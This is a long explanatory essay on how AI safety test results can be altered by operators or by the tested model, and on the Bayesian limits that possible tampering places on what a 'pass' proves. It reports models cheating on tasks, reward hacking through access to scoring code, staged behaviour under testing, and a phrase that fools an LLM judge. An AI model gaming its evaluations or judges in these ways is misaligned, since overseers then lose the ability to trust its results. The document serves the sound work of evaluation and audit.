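# Keeping AI Safety Test Results Trustworthy When the System or Its Operator Could Alter Them

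## The parties to a safety test and the points where its results can be altered

People use AI safety tests to judge how much harm an AI system could do. Many check for dangerous capabilities, such as a language model's ability to help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network. Companies, governments and outside laboratories run these tests, and the results inform decisions about release, purchase, insurance and law. The people making those decisions need to receive the results unaltered. But the company with the most to lose from a bad result often owns the model, the computers that run it and the test logs. Some models also now interfere with their own scoring. The tools for protecting results under these conditions come mostly from the older fields of cryptography, statistics, financial audit and arms control.

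### Four roles

Suppose a company has trained a new model and wants to sell it. A regulator wants to know whether the model can break into corporate networks without expert help. An outside laboratory gives the model 40 intrusion tasks, under an agreed rule that the model fails if it solves five or more. Some weeks later, the regulator receives a one-page report with the word "pass" on it.

The model is the *system*. The company is the *operator*, which runs the system and often the equipment the test runs on. The laboratory is the *evaluator*, meaning whoever designs, runs or scores the test. The regulator is the *relying party*, which uses the result to judge risk without having watched the test; customers, insurers and the public can be relying parties too. One organisation may hold two of these roles, most often when a company tests its own model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026),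 in *Frontier AI Auditing*, think outsiders are right to distrust that arrangement, given its record in other industries.

A real case from June 2026 involved the same roles. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and published its findings, so OpenAI was the operator, METR the evaluator and the public the relying party. Regulators now read such findings too. According to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to demand information about general-purpose models, or access to them, began on 2 August 2026.

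### What a "pass" is worth

Before the test, the regulator estimates from experience with similar models that this one has a 20% chance of being dangerous. This estimate is her *prior*. As odds, it is 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, that the model is safe.

Now suppose that a safe model passes the test 90% of the time and a dangerous one 10% of the time, since either can have a lucky or unlucky run at 40 tasks. A pass is then nine times more probable from a safe model than from a dangerous one. That nine is the *likelihood ratio*, and Bayes' rule in its odds form is a single multiplication:

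new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Multiplying the prior odds of 4 to 1 by nine gives odds of 36 to 1 that the model is safe, so a pass lowers the chance that it is dangerous from 20% to just under 3%. Among 1,000 such models, 720 of the 800 safe ones and 20 of the 200 dangerous ones would pass, which is the same 36 to 1 ratio. A fail has a likelihood ratio of one ninth, which lowers the odds to 4 to 9 and raises the chance of danger to about 69%.

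The 90% and the 10% describe the *observation channel*, the whole path from what the system does in the test to the result the decision-maker reads. The channel is expressed as the probability of each reported result given each true state. It includes the connection to the company's servers, the scoring script, the folder where the log is stored and the email that carries the report. The 10% therefore has to cover everything that could turn a dangerous model's result into a pass, including somebody changing it on purpose.

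### Six points along the channel

Suppose that the company's model, tested as agreed, would solve seven of the 40 tasks. The regulator ought to read "fail".

Problems can start with the choice of test. The company may propose tasks that it knows from private trials the model does badly on, and an evaluator anxious to keep a client may agree. The regulator then sees a real pass on a test with a respected name. *Tampering* means deliberately changing a test's inputs, execution, scoring, record or report so that the result no longer reflects what the agreed test would have shown. It includes swapping the tasks after the test is agreed but not, strictly speaking, choosing a lenient test beforehand. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much the choice of tasks can matter. The researchers altered AI systems one component at a time and checked whether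 scoring the answers would reveal the change. When they modified the text after the model had produced it, 62% of the answers still passed a simple rule-based scorer. None passed on the tasks that probed for leaked secrets, so a test without those tasks would have made the system look far better.

The company could also alter the result by serving a different version of the model. The evaluator usually connects over the internet to a model on the company's computers and must trust the company about which version is answering. A weaker version might solve three tasks, and the regulator would then read an accurate report about the wrong model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found none that lets an outsider verify that the model it serves is the one in its safety evaluation. For example, OpenAI's safety document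 for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers can call dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the document does not link the two sets of names. Seven of the nine companies publish safety figures, so a lack of testing does not explain the gap. The study relies on public documents and ordinary customer access, so it measures what outsiders can check and is not evidence that any company swapped a model.

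The tested model sometimes differs from the released one. In April 2025 the model-ranking site LMArena said that the Llama 4 model Meta had entered had been customised to appeal to human raters, and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Many mismatches are innocent. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. Disclosure rules help somewhat. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, requires developers to state which tested versions were identical to the released one, or that none was, though a false statement would also meet this requirement.

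The operator has the most practical control while the test is running. An engineer can cap the number of attempts, or leave on a safety filter that refuses questions about hacking. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes both problems for evaluators without special access. Guardrails can hide what a model can do, and rate limits on queries can leave too little data for a significant result. If such restrictions reduced the number of solved tasks from seven to three, the regulator could not tell from the score whether the model was unable to solve the rest or never got the chance. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final one, which is a sensible precaution against filters hiding the model's abilities.

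Judgements made in scoring can change a result greatly. METR tried to estimate the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The model had cheated on some of the tasks. The estimate was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. An evaluator who chose the scoring rule after seeing the data, without disclosing that they had done so, could have reported whichever figure they preferred. In the example of the 40 tasks, disqualifying three of the seven solutions on a technicality would be enough to alter the result. Sometimes the system being tested can access the scoring code, as it could in the experiments in *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026).

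The crudest way to alter a result is to edit it in storage. Once the result is saved to a file, anyone who can write to that file can change a 7 to a 4, whether they are an administrator at the company, an employee of the laboratory or an intruder. The log will still look in order to the regulator.

The report is the last point where results can be altered. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. METR had negotiated better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. None of the four companies could veto publication, but any participant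 could leave without public notice before approving the use of its private information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company began the process and left.

An evaluator's access determines how many of these points it can watch. Brundage and colleagues grade audits into four levels by how much the auditor must take on trust. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks and is done mainly through the company's interface. The auditors take the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect intentional concealment. The second level adds a check that the tested model is the deployed one and can expose cherry-picked results, but the auditors still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. The third should catch most concealment, and only the fourth is designed to detect a determined deceiver. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice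 at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible. A regulator reading a "pass" at that time was therefore trusting the operator about many of these points.

### Four properties that people confuse

"The result has integrity" sounds like a complete assurance. It covers one of four things a relying party needs.

*Integrity* means that nobody has altered the record without authorisation since its creation. *Authenticity* means that the record comes from its stated source. *Completeness* means that nothing is left out, and *validity* means that the test measures what people take it to measure. Sources use these terms inconsistently. The security glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, has more than twenty definitions of *integrity*; several include authenticity, and one is "Quality of being complete and unaltered." Its entry for *authenticity* is more consistent and centres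 on origin from the purported source. In AI testing, *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), which describes a safety benchmark for chatbots, uses "integrity" for whether the benchmark measures what it should, which is validity. Arms inspectors have a similar problem with "authentication", which covers both confidence that the monitoring equipment reports accurately and assurance that the data came from that equipment, in the right time window, unaltered (Tolk, 2015, *Authentication in Arms Control*).

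The properties come apart because each can fail while the other three hold.

Only integrity fails when the laboratory runs a sound test and files its full log, but a company administrator then changes a 7 in the log to a 4. Only authenticity fails when a company employee honestly reruns the laboratory's test, records every result, and sends the accurate file to the regulator under the laboratory's letterhead, though the laboratory has never seen it.

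The published results on Chatbot Arena, LMArena's public ranking, were incomplete. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private model variants there shortly before releasing Llama 4, with no duty to publish all the scores. If a company enters 27 equally good variants, chance alone will put one of them on top, and publishing only that score makes the model look better than it is, even if every score is accurate. This is called *selective reporting*, and inspecting the published score won't reveal it.

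Volkswagen's diesel emissions tests show how a test can lack validity. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen and its sister companies installed software on about 590,000 diesel vehicles that detected an emissions test and turned on the full emission controls only during the test. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Even if the test station's instruments were accurate and the station filed every reading, the regulator could not rely on the results to learn what the cars emitted on the road. An AI system that behaves differently because someone is testing it creates the same problem, called *staged behaviour*.

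### Hashes and signatures

Two basic cryptographic tools protect records. A *cryptographic hash* function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which serves as the file's fingerprint. With the common function SHA-256, "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. The same file always produces the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that produce the same one. If the laboratory sends the regulator the hash of its log on the day of the test, she can hash the log that arrives a month later and compare the two. If someone has changed the 7 to a 4, the hashes will differ. This check works only if the original hash reached her by a route the company could not alter.

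Hashes can identify a model version too. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each deployment with a hash of its contents, and Abraham and Bucknall found no other provider or host in their sample that does the equivalent. But a hash covers only the files someone chose to include, and it changes with any edit to them, important or not. Su and colleagues reworded a system's standing instructions and got a different hash, although none of the system's decisions changed. They then altered an unhashed setting that controls randomness in the answers, and a third of the outputs changed while every hash still matched.

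A *digital signature* also shows who issued a result. The laboratory holds a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Its software computes a signature from the private key and the text "7 of 40 solved: fail", and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text. If the company edits the 7, the check fails, and the company cannot make a valid new signature without the private key. According to NIST's *Integrity authentication* entry, the assurance is that nobody has modified the data since the signature was created. It doesn't cover errors made before signing, so the laboratory can validly sign a mistaken result, or an honest result about the wrong model. The company can also withhold a validly signed "fail".

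## How possible tampering limits what a test result can prove

Suppose the laboratory improves its test, so that a safe model passes 95% of the time and a dangerous one still passes 10% of the time. The regulator again starts from a 20% chance of danger. If nobody can interfere, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, which raises the odds of safety from 4:1 to 38:1 and lowers the chance of danger to 2.6%.

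Now let the company interfere. The *tampering probability*, written t, is the probability that somebody turns a dangerous system's result into a pass. Take t = 0.3. Three times in ten, a dangerous model passes because the company changed the result. The other seven times the test runs honestly, and the model gets through by luck 10% of the time. Its total chance of passing is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.37

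The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 0.95/0.37, about 2.6, and the chance of danger after a pass is 8.9%. Among 1,000 such models, 760 of the 800 safe ones pass, and 74 of the 200 dangerous ones pass, 60 through tampering and 14 through luck. The regulator has to discount every pass, including those from companies that didn't tamper, because she can't tell which companies did.

### Why more passes stop helping

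She could ask for more tests. With honest reporting this works extremely well: two passes bring the risk down to 0.28% and three to 0.03%. It works much less well when the same tampering affects every test, as it does when a company serves a weaker model to every evaluator or controls the server that holds all the logs. A dangerous model then passes n tests in a row with probability t + (1 − t) × 0.10ⁿ, and the likelihood ratio of n passes is

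0.95ⁿ / (t + (1 − t) × 0.10ⁿ)

The top of this fraction is at most 1 and the bottom is at least t, so the ratio is at most 1/t. For t = 0.3 the limit is 3.3, so the odds of safety can rise to at most 13.3 to 1, and the risk stays above 7.0% however many tests the model passes. For t = 0.01 the limit is 100 and the risk stays above 0.25%.

| Passes in a row | Risk, no tampering | Risk, t = 0.01 | Risk, t = 0.3 |
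|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 0.28% | 0.55% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.32% | 8.1% |
| 10 | below 0.0001% | 0.42% | 11.1% |
| 24 | below 0.0001% | 0.85% | 20.4% |
| Floor | 0% | 0.25% | 7.0% |

In the last column, the risk starts to rise again after two passes. A safe model fails one test in twenty, so it has only a 60% chance of passing ten in a row, while a crudely falsified record shows a pass every time. After 24 straight passes, the regulator should be slightly more worried than before any testing. A careful tamperer would leave in a few failures, and if the forged results follow the same pattern as a safe model's real ones, the risk levels off at 7.0%.

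The regulator can also use these figures to decide where to spend money. Starting from one test at t = 0.3, adding a second lowers the risk from 8.9% to 7.8%. Halving t to 0.15 instead lowers it to 5.8%, which no number of extra tests could achieve at t = 0.3. At t = 0.01, a second test helps more than preventing tampering. It cuts the risk from 2.8% to 0.55%, while eliminating tampering would only lower it to 2.6%. As a rough rule, the regulator should reduce whichever is larger, the chance that a dangerous model passes because of tampering or the chance that it passes by luck.

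Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the general term *evidential ceiling* for this kind of limit, defined as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds under a fixed testing budget. The ceiling depends on the observation channel and the budget. Rescoring or combining the results afterwards cannot raise it, because processing data never adds information about where the data came from (the data processing inequality).

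One of Kaur's calculations shows how much even a small t can weaken a result. The test is meant to distinguish a model that gives harmful output on 1% of prompts from one that does so on 0.5%. With honest reporting, a run of 915 prompts with no harmful output shifts the odds by a factor of 100 toward the better model. The better model has about a 1.02% chance of such a clean run. If there is a 1% chance that somebody deletes the worse model's harmful outputs from the record, the worse model has a 1.01% chance of appearing to have a clean run, almost all of it from deletion. The likelihood ratio falls from 100 to 1.01, so the clean run provides almost no evidence that the tested model is the better one.

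The same 1% hardly affected the pass/fail test, because a safe model usually passes it. Under ordinary Bayesian updating, only the ratio between the result's probability if the model is safe and its probability if the model is unsafe matters, even if both are tiny. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, show that this no longer holds for a reader who doubts that the test was run as described. Such a reader takes a weighted average of the probabilities under the described test and under another explanation of where the result came from. The other explanation gains weight when the described test makes the result unlikely whether or not the model is safe. Their example is an email from a work acquaintance asking for money, which is so unlikely that the recipient suspects a scam.

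### Tampering with some of the tests

The 1/t limit assumes that one act of tampering covers everything. If each test instead had its own 30% chance of tampering, three passes would bring the risk down to 1.5%, so it matters a great deal whether the tests are independent. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* treats sources as independent when each source's report depends on the fact it is about and other sources' reports do not affect it. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) works out the correct update when sources are not independent. Several observations from one source, such as ten tests run on one company's servers, share that source's unknown reliability, so a reader can't multiply their likelihood ratios as if they were separate.

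Since the 1960s, statisticians have studied a more hopeful case, in which the adversary can corrupt only a limited share of the data. Peter Huber found the best test for this case. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) explains that his test clips the likelihood ratio of each observation so that a few forged ones can't outweigh the rest. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, extend the idea to broader hypotheses and find that the evidence still grows exponentially as data accumulate. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) shows that clipped tests also work against an adversary who adapts to the data.

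Test results can be much stronger evidence when the company can falsify only some of them. Suppose ten separate laboratories test the model, and the company can falsify up to three results of its choice after seeing all ten. A dangerous model can then show ten passes only if at least seven laboratories pass it honestly. The chance of that is about 9 in a million, while a safe model has a 60% chance of showing ten passes, so the likelihood ratio is about 66,000. If the company instead has a 30% chance of controlling all ten results, the ratio cannot exceed about 3.3.

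### What a reported failure is worth

A company has no obvious reason to turn its own pass into a fail, so reported failures remain believable. With t = 0.3, a dangerous model is reported as failing 63% of the time and a safe one 5%. The dangerous model is therefore 12.6 times as likely to get a reported failure, compared with 18 times under honest reporting. A reported failure raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 76%, rather than the 82% an honest test would give. If the company also turns fails into passes equally often for safe models that failed by chance, the safe failure rate drops to 3.5% and the ratio returns to 18.

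This would change if someone wanted the model to fail, such as a competitor with access to the laboratory. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, covers evidence that an investigator knows about only from another person's report. It assigns the report two "lie factors", one for each direction, because a witness may be more willing to lie one way than the other. The regulator likewise needs separate estimates for forged passes and forged failures.

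### Predictable drift

Suppose now that t is 0.3 and the regulator assumes everyone is honest. She moves to 2.6% after each pass and to 82% after each fail. She also expects passes 78% of the time, and with that frequency her average belief after the test would be 20%, exactly where she began. But passes really arrive 83.4% of the time. Her average belief after the test is therefore

0.834 × 2.6% + 0.166 × 81.8% ≈ 15.7%

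On average, each test lowers her estimate of a model's risk by more than four percentage points, even though no model has become safer. Out of every 1,000 models, 834 pass. She thinks about 21 of those are dangerous, but the actual number is 74.

Correct updating rules this out. With the right figures, 8.9% after a pass and 75.9% after a fail, the estimate is still 20% on average. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states the general rule that the expected posterior equals the prior. Someone who knows that the evidence will lower her estimate on average should lower it already. Here, an update is *invalid* when it uses a likelihood ratio that differs from the channel's real one and so produces a drift that a better-informed person could predict.

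The regulator won't notice the drift by examining her own reasoning. According to *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics* (2024), people who learn with a wrong model expect the rule to hold because they do not question the model, but it generally fails for them. A company that knows how often it tampers can make the prediction that the regulator can't, and has a reason to welcome more testing.

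### Hidden failures without dishonesty

The same limits appear when nobody intends to deceive. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses evidence with a *hidden failure state*, a rare fault that biases every measurement in the same direction. Its simplest example is a Roman pot dug up in Britain, which is equally likely to be British or Italian. British clay contains a trace element, and a laboratory test for it gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. One pot in a hundred comes from a maker who added the element during production, and such a pot tests positive 90% of the time wherever it was made. The probability that the pot is British peaks at about 95% after five consecutive positive tests. Further positives make it more likely that the maker added the element, so the probability that the pot is British falls back towards 50%.

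The same effect occurs in police line-ups. Gunn and colleagues used experimental data to assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased, so that witnesses choose the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. Starting from even odds, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks after three unanimous witnesses, without reaching 95%, and falls to about 52% after thirteen. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten agreeing witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant went free if all the judges condemned him. They recommend an upper threshold as well as a lower one wherever such faults are possible.

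The paper's last example has the same formula as the repeated safety test. Cryptographic software often has to check that a number is prime. One round of the standard Rabin-Miller check wrongly accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so k rounds should wrongly accept it with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ. But a stray memory error can alter the program so that it accepts everything. If the probability of such an error is p, the chance of a wrong acceptance is 4⁻ᵏ(1 − p) + p, which is never less than p, however many rounds are run. After the program has spent a month in memory, p is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³, more than 2⁸⁰ times the error rate the software's designers were aiming for. Memory that corrects its own errors helps because it reduces p, which is equivalent to lowering t.

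Unlike a memory fault, a company that learns the regulator distrusts perfect scores can supply imperfect ones. Suspicion of results that look too good will therefore catch accidents and clumsy tampering more reliably than careful tampering.

### Deception as a rival explanation

The physicist E. T. Jaynes described the problem as one of missing hypotheses. In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook on probability theory, Jaynes (2003) discusses a published experiment in which a woman guessed cards with a one-in-five chance of being right each time. By chance alone, she would be expected to guess about 7,420 of 37,100 cards correctly, give or take 77. The reported count was 9,410. If chance and telepathy were the only possible explanations, anyone who had not thought telepathy very improbable beforehand should now assign it a probability with more than 100 nines after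 the decimal point.

Jaynes remained unconvinced because the experimenters might have made recording errors, missed a small mirror, left out her bad days or invented the data. He called all of these "deception", even the innocent mistakes. Each would make the reported score about as likely as real telepathy would, and he thought each was more plausible to begin with. The score ruled out chance but did not distinguish telepathy from deception, so an even higher score would only have strengthened his belief in deception.

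A pass on a safety test also has three possible explanations: the model is safe, it is dangerous and passed by chance, or it is dangerous and somebody changed the result. In the example of 1,000 models at t = 0.3, requiring a second pass reduces the number of dangerous models that pass by chance from 14 to about one, but all 60 with tampered results still pass.

Jaynes had faced this problem as the person making the claim. He and a colleague developed a method of analysing signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude, and other researchers did not believe them at first. Jaynes thought a claim of 50% improvement would have convinced people at once. He and his colleague won over the doubters by giving away the programs, so that anyone could try them on data they chose. This directly lowered the probability of deception, which even more impressive results could not have done.

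### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

Tampering matters most where a safety claim involves a very small probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why with the example of a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the probability the reader wants is

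P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, so the reader's estimate should be about a thousand times the reported risk.

One safety analysis of a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York state, used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance of one possible disaster below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being unsound. The collider had already run for five years when two other researchers found a real gap in the reasoning, though their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower. *Judicial Review of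 Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to the Large Hadron Collider, for which one physicist had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. It concludes that the upper limit on the risk depends mostly on the chance that the assessment is flawed.

Suppose a company reports that its model passed six independent tests, each of which a dangerous model passes only 10% of the time. Without tampering, a dangerous model would have a one in a million chance of passing all six. If there is a 1% chance (t = 0.01) that tampering would make a dangerous model pass the whole set, its chance of passing rises to about one in a hundred.

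Ord and colleagues set deliberate fraud aside, but fraud makes the second term of their formula larger. In their example, catastrophe remains very unlikely even if the argument is flawed, because an arithmetic error is not evidence that the danger is real. Tampering is such evidence, because a company has the most reason to change a result when the model is dangerous. Their main remedy, adding a second independent argument, applies better to tampering. They point out that it reduces the chance that every argument fails, and testing at separate laboratories similarly reduces the chance that every test fails, provided the company can't interfere with all of them.

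### Does a valid update need an integrity guarantee?

The case that it does can be set out in steps.

1. The regulator sees a report, so she needs the likelihood ratio of the report, which depends on the whole observation channel.
2. Anyone who can change the report can change that ratio. If the same tampering covers all the tests, their passes together can never have a ratio above 1/t.
3. If she uses a ratio that differs from the real one, her beliefs will drift in a predictable direction.
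4. The passes themselves say very little about t.
5. So she can update validly only if she learns about t from somewhere else, and a pass can be strong evidence only if what she learns is that t is small.

An *integrity guarantee* here means any reason for believing that t is small that does not rest on the operator's word.

Steps 1 to 3 follow from the arithmetic, and most of the doubt concerns step 4. Suppose the regulator thinks that t is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.3. After a pass, the probability that t is 0.3 rises only from 50% to 51.6%, because most passes come from safe models, which pass without tampering.

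Palonen (2016), in *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events*, argues that a large body of uniform testimony suggests that witnesses are generally reliable, because unreliable witnesses would tell different stories. In his model, this makes even a single report of an unusual event believable, with a probability of about one half. But the model assumes, as Palonen states, that a witness is equally likely to err in either direction, and tampering produces errors in only one. Honesty and tampering would therefore both produce a long list of passes, so the regulator can't use the uniformity to tell them apart.

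The argument overstates one point, since a regulator who ignored the tests completely would also avoid drift, though she would learn nothing. Validity requires her to have the right t, which may be large, but she can learn much from the test only if t is small.

### Putting tampering into the model

If she knows that t is 0.3, she can include it in the calculation and assign an 8.9% probability of danger to every model that passes. This restores validity without guarantees, since 8.9% of those models will be dangerous. The test is still weaker than it would be without tampering, because the tampering has destroyed information that no later analysis can recover.

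The assessor also needs an estimate of t, the probability of tampering, which an interested party controls. Suppose that for years nothing important depended on the test and t was 0.01. She then makes a pass a condition of sale, which gives the company a reason to tamper. If t rises to 0.3 and she doesn't update her estimate, she will still take a pass to mean a 2.8% risk when the risk is 8.9%. An honest assessor usually corrects errors by recalibrating against past outcomes, but this comes too late if the company changes its conduct in response. Robust statistics doesn't provide t either. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* notes that nobody can estimate the contaminated share of the data without knowing what form the contamination takes.

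She can still use a range. If t is between 0.01 and 0.3, the risk after one pass is between 2.8% and 8.9%. Weighting the two extremes equally gives 5.9%. Reporting a range is more honest than inventing a single figure, but a company's lawyers and its critics will argue for opposite ends of it.

Working backwards from the decision is often more useful. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) does this for process tracing, which tests causal explanations against evidence from a particular case. It works out how biased the search for evidence would have to be to change the conclusion. In one example, the search would have to be more than twice as likely to find a favourable observation as an unfavourable one.

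Suppose the regulator will approve the model if the risk is below 5%. One pass is enough if t is below about 11%, but no number of passes is enough if t is above about 21%. She may not know t but still have good grounds for thinking it is under 11%, perhaps because the test makes falsification difficult or because the company can't reach the equipment. This seems the most practical form of the calculation, and it shows her how strong a guarantee she needs. The threshold also depends on the test's error rates without tampering, and publishing only the best of several runs would raise the 10% error rate without anyone altering a record.

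### What an operator's log can establish

Many decisions about AI systems rest on the operator's logs instead of a separate test. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal account of what conclusions such logs can support. It considers an organisation that runs an AI agent and wants to change it, for example by adding a gate that blocks actions a monitoring model scores as risky. An insurer or auditor wants to use the existing logs to work out how much harm the changed agent would do.

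The result is an *identified set*, meaning all the values of the risk that are consistent with the logs. If the set contains one value, the logs determine the risk exactly. Otherwise they give only a range. Even a range depends on two assumptions that need support from outside the logs. The first is that nothing changed except what was declared, which rules out, for instance, a new model running under an old name. The second is that the agent did not react to the change in advance, as it might if it had read about the gate in its instructions.

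Missing details in a log can limit a test result more than a shortage of episodes does. Suppose a gate would have stopped an agent at its second step, and the log records only that the agent caused harm at some point. The gate would have prevented harm at the third step but not at the first, so the log doesn't show whether the gate would have helped. From 300 logged episodes, Zhao and colleagues could certify that harm would occur in at most 6.4% of episodes when the log recorded the timing, but could certify only a limit of 15.9% when it did not. Logging more episodes without the timing would not remove the ambiguity, just as more passes cannot lower the floor that t sets.

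Collecting a different kind of evidence can settle questions that existing logs leave open. Zhao and colleagues also studied gates that let the agent try again after a refusal, although the original logs contained no such retries. They would approve a gate only if harm occurred in at most 25% of episodes. From a log of 7,200 episodes, they could only place the harm rate between 24.4% and 34.5% for one gate and between 10.0% and 45.1% for another, which did not show whether either gate met the limit. They then restored saved copies of the agent's working environment and reran only the episodes that each gate would have interrupted. The new estimates were 27.9% and 15.8%, close to the 28.8% and 16.5% found in live trials, and the second gate qualified.

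All of this assumes that the log is accurate. If the operator could have erased the harm from up to 5% of episodes, the certified limit of 6.4% would have to rise to 11.4%. If the operator could have edited any number of episodes, the log provides no upper limit on harm. Zhao and colleagues also warn that an operator could leave every entry intact and still choose a definition of loss or a margin of error that favours approval. They recommend declaring these choices and the decision rule before anyone reads the results.

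## How manipulation differs from honest miscalibration

A report can be wrong even if nobody has interfered with it. Some assessors are always too optimistic, and a reader who knows this can allow for it. The usual way to find and remove such errors is to compare an assessor's past statements with what happened. This works much less well when someone distorts reports to influence a decision, so a regulator needs to know which problem she has.

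### What calibration means

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A. P. Dawid defined it with weather forecasts in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they give a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other probability they state. On a plot of observed frequencies against stated probabilities, a well-calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal.

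Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, also give a score. If a forecaster stated the probability p on n(p) days out of t, and it rained on a fraction ρ(p) of those days, the score is

Σ (n(p)/t) × (ρ(p) − p)²

with the sum running over every p the forecaster used. Zero is perfect. Experts can do very badly on this measure. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that optimistic pundits gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that came about only 15% of the time.

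An honest assessor can be badly miscalibrated and still useful if her reports have a stable relation to the truth. Suppose she gave each of 500 AI products a 2% chance of causing a serious incident within a year, and 40 of them did. Her "2%" has meant 8%, or somewhere between 6% and 11% allowing for chance. The next time she says 2%, the regulator should read it as 8%, and a regulator who approves only products with a risk below 5% should refuse this one. The regulator can make this correction without the assessor changing anything, but it requires a long record. With only 50 past reports, there is about a one in twelve chance that no more than one product causes an incident, in which case the assessor's 2% would look right or even too high.

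The same kind of correction works for automated scoring. Laboratories often have one language model mark another's answers, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct the marks using a sample that humans have also marked. If the judge accepts a fraction q₁ of right answers, rejects a fraction q₀ of wrong ones and accepts a fraction p̂ overall, the true share of right answers is

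(p̂ + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, the formula corrects a raw score of 60% to 50%. It still works if the new test is harder than the human-marked sample, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. Interpreting 2% as 8% is less robust because it also requires dangerous products to be about as common as before.

### Why manipulation defeats the correction

A reader can use a track record to correct a report only if she knows how past cases turned out, the new case resembles them, and the relation between reports and the truth stays the same once she starts using it to make corrections.

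Outcomes can be missing from the records without any dishonesty. *Naive calibration* (Antler and Bachi, 2026) studies a decision-maker whose own actions affect which cases enter her records. For example, a regulator who refuses every product with a bad report never learns how many of those products would have been harmless. A dishonest company can make this gap much worse, because it often controls the incident logs as well as the test reports. If it hides 30 of the 40 incidents in the example, the record shows ten in 500, and a 2% forecast looks perfectly calibrated.

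A company's past reports may also have been honest even if its new one is not. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models people who become credible by supplying accurate information and may later benefit from exploiting that reputation. A company could report honestly on 200 minor products, then falsify the result for the next one, which is worth more than all the others together. Studying the first 200 reports would not help the regulator find the distortion, because those reports were honest. Exploiting a reputation doesn't necessarily end it, either. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) shows that when honest information is sometimes wrong anyway, opportunists can mislead investors repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

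The third condition fails because a strategic company reacts to the correction. If the regulator starts multiplying every reported risk by four, an honest assessor will still report 2% for a product whose risk is 8%. A company that wants approval can report 1% instead, which the regulator corrects to only 4%, so she approves the product. After enough incidents she will multiply by eight, and the company can then report 0.5%.

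Correcting a score for the automated judge's errors can even make the score less accurate. Suppose the company discovers a phrase that makes the judge accept 80% of wrong answers instead of 30%. A model that is right half the time then gets a raw score of 85%, and the correction formula, which still uses the old error rates, raises it to 92%.

### Opposite worlds with the same record

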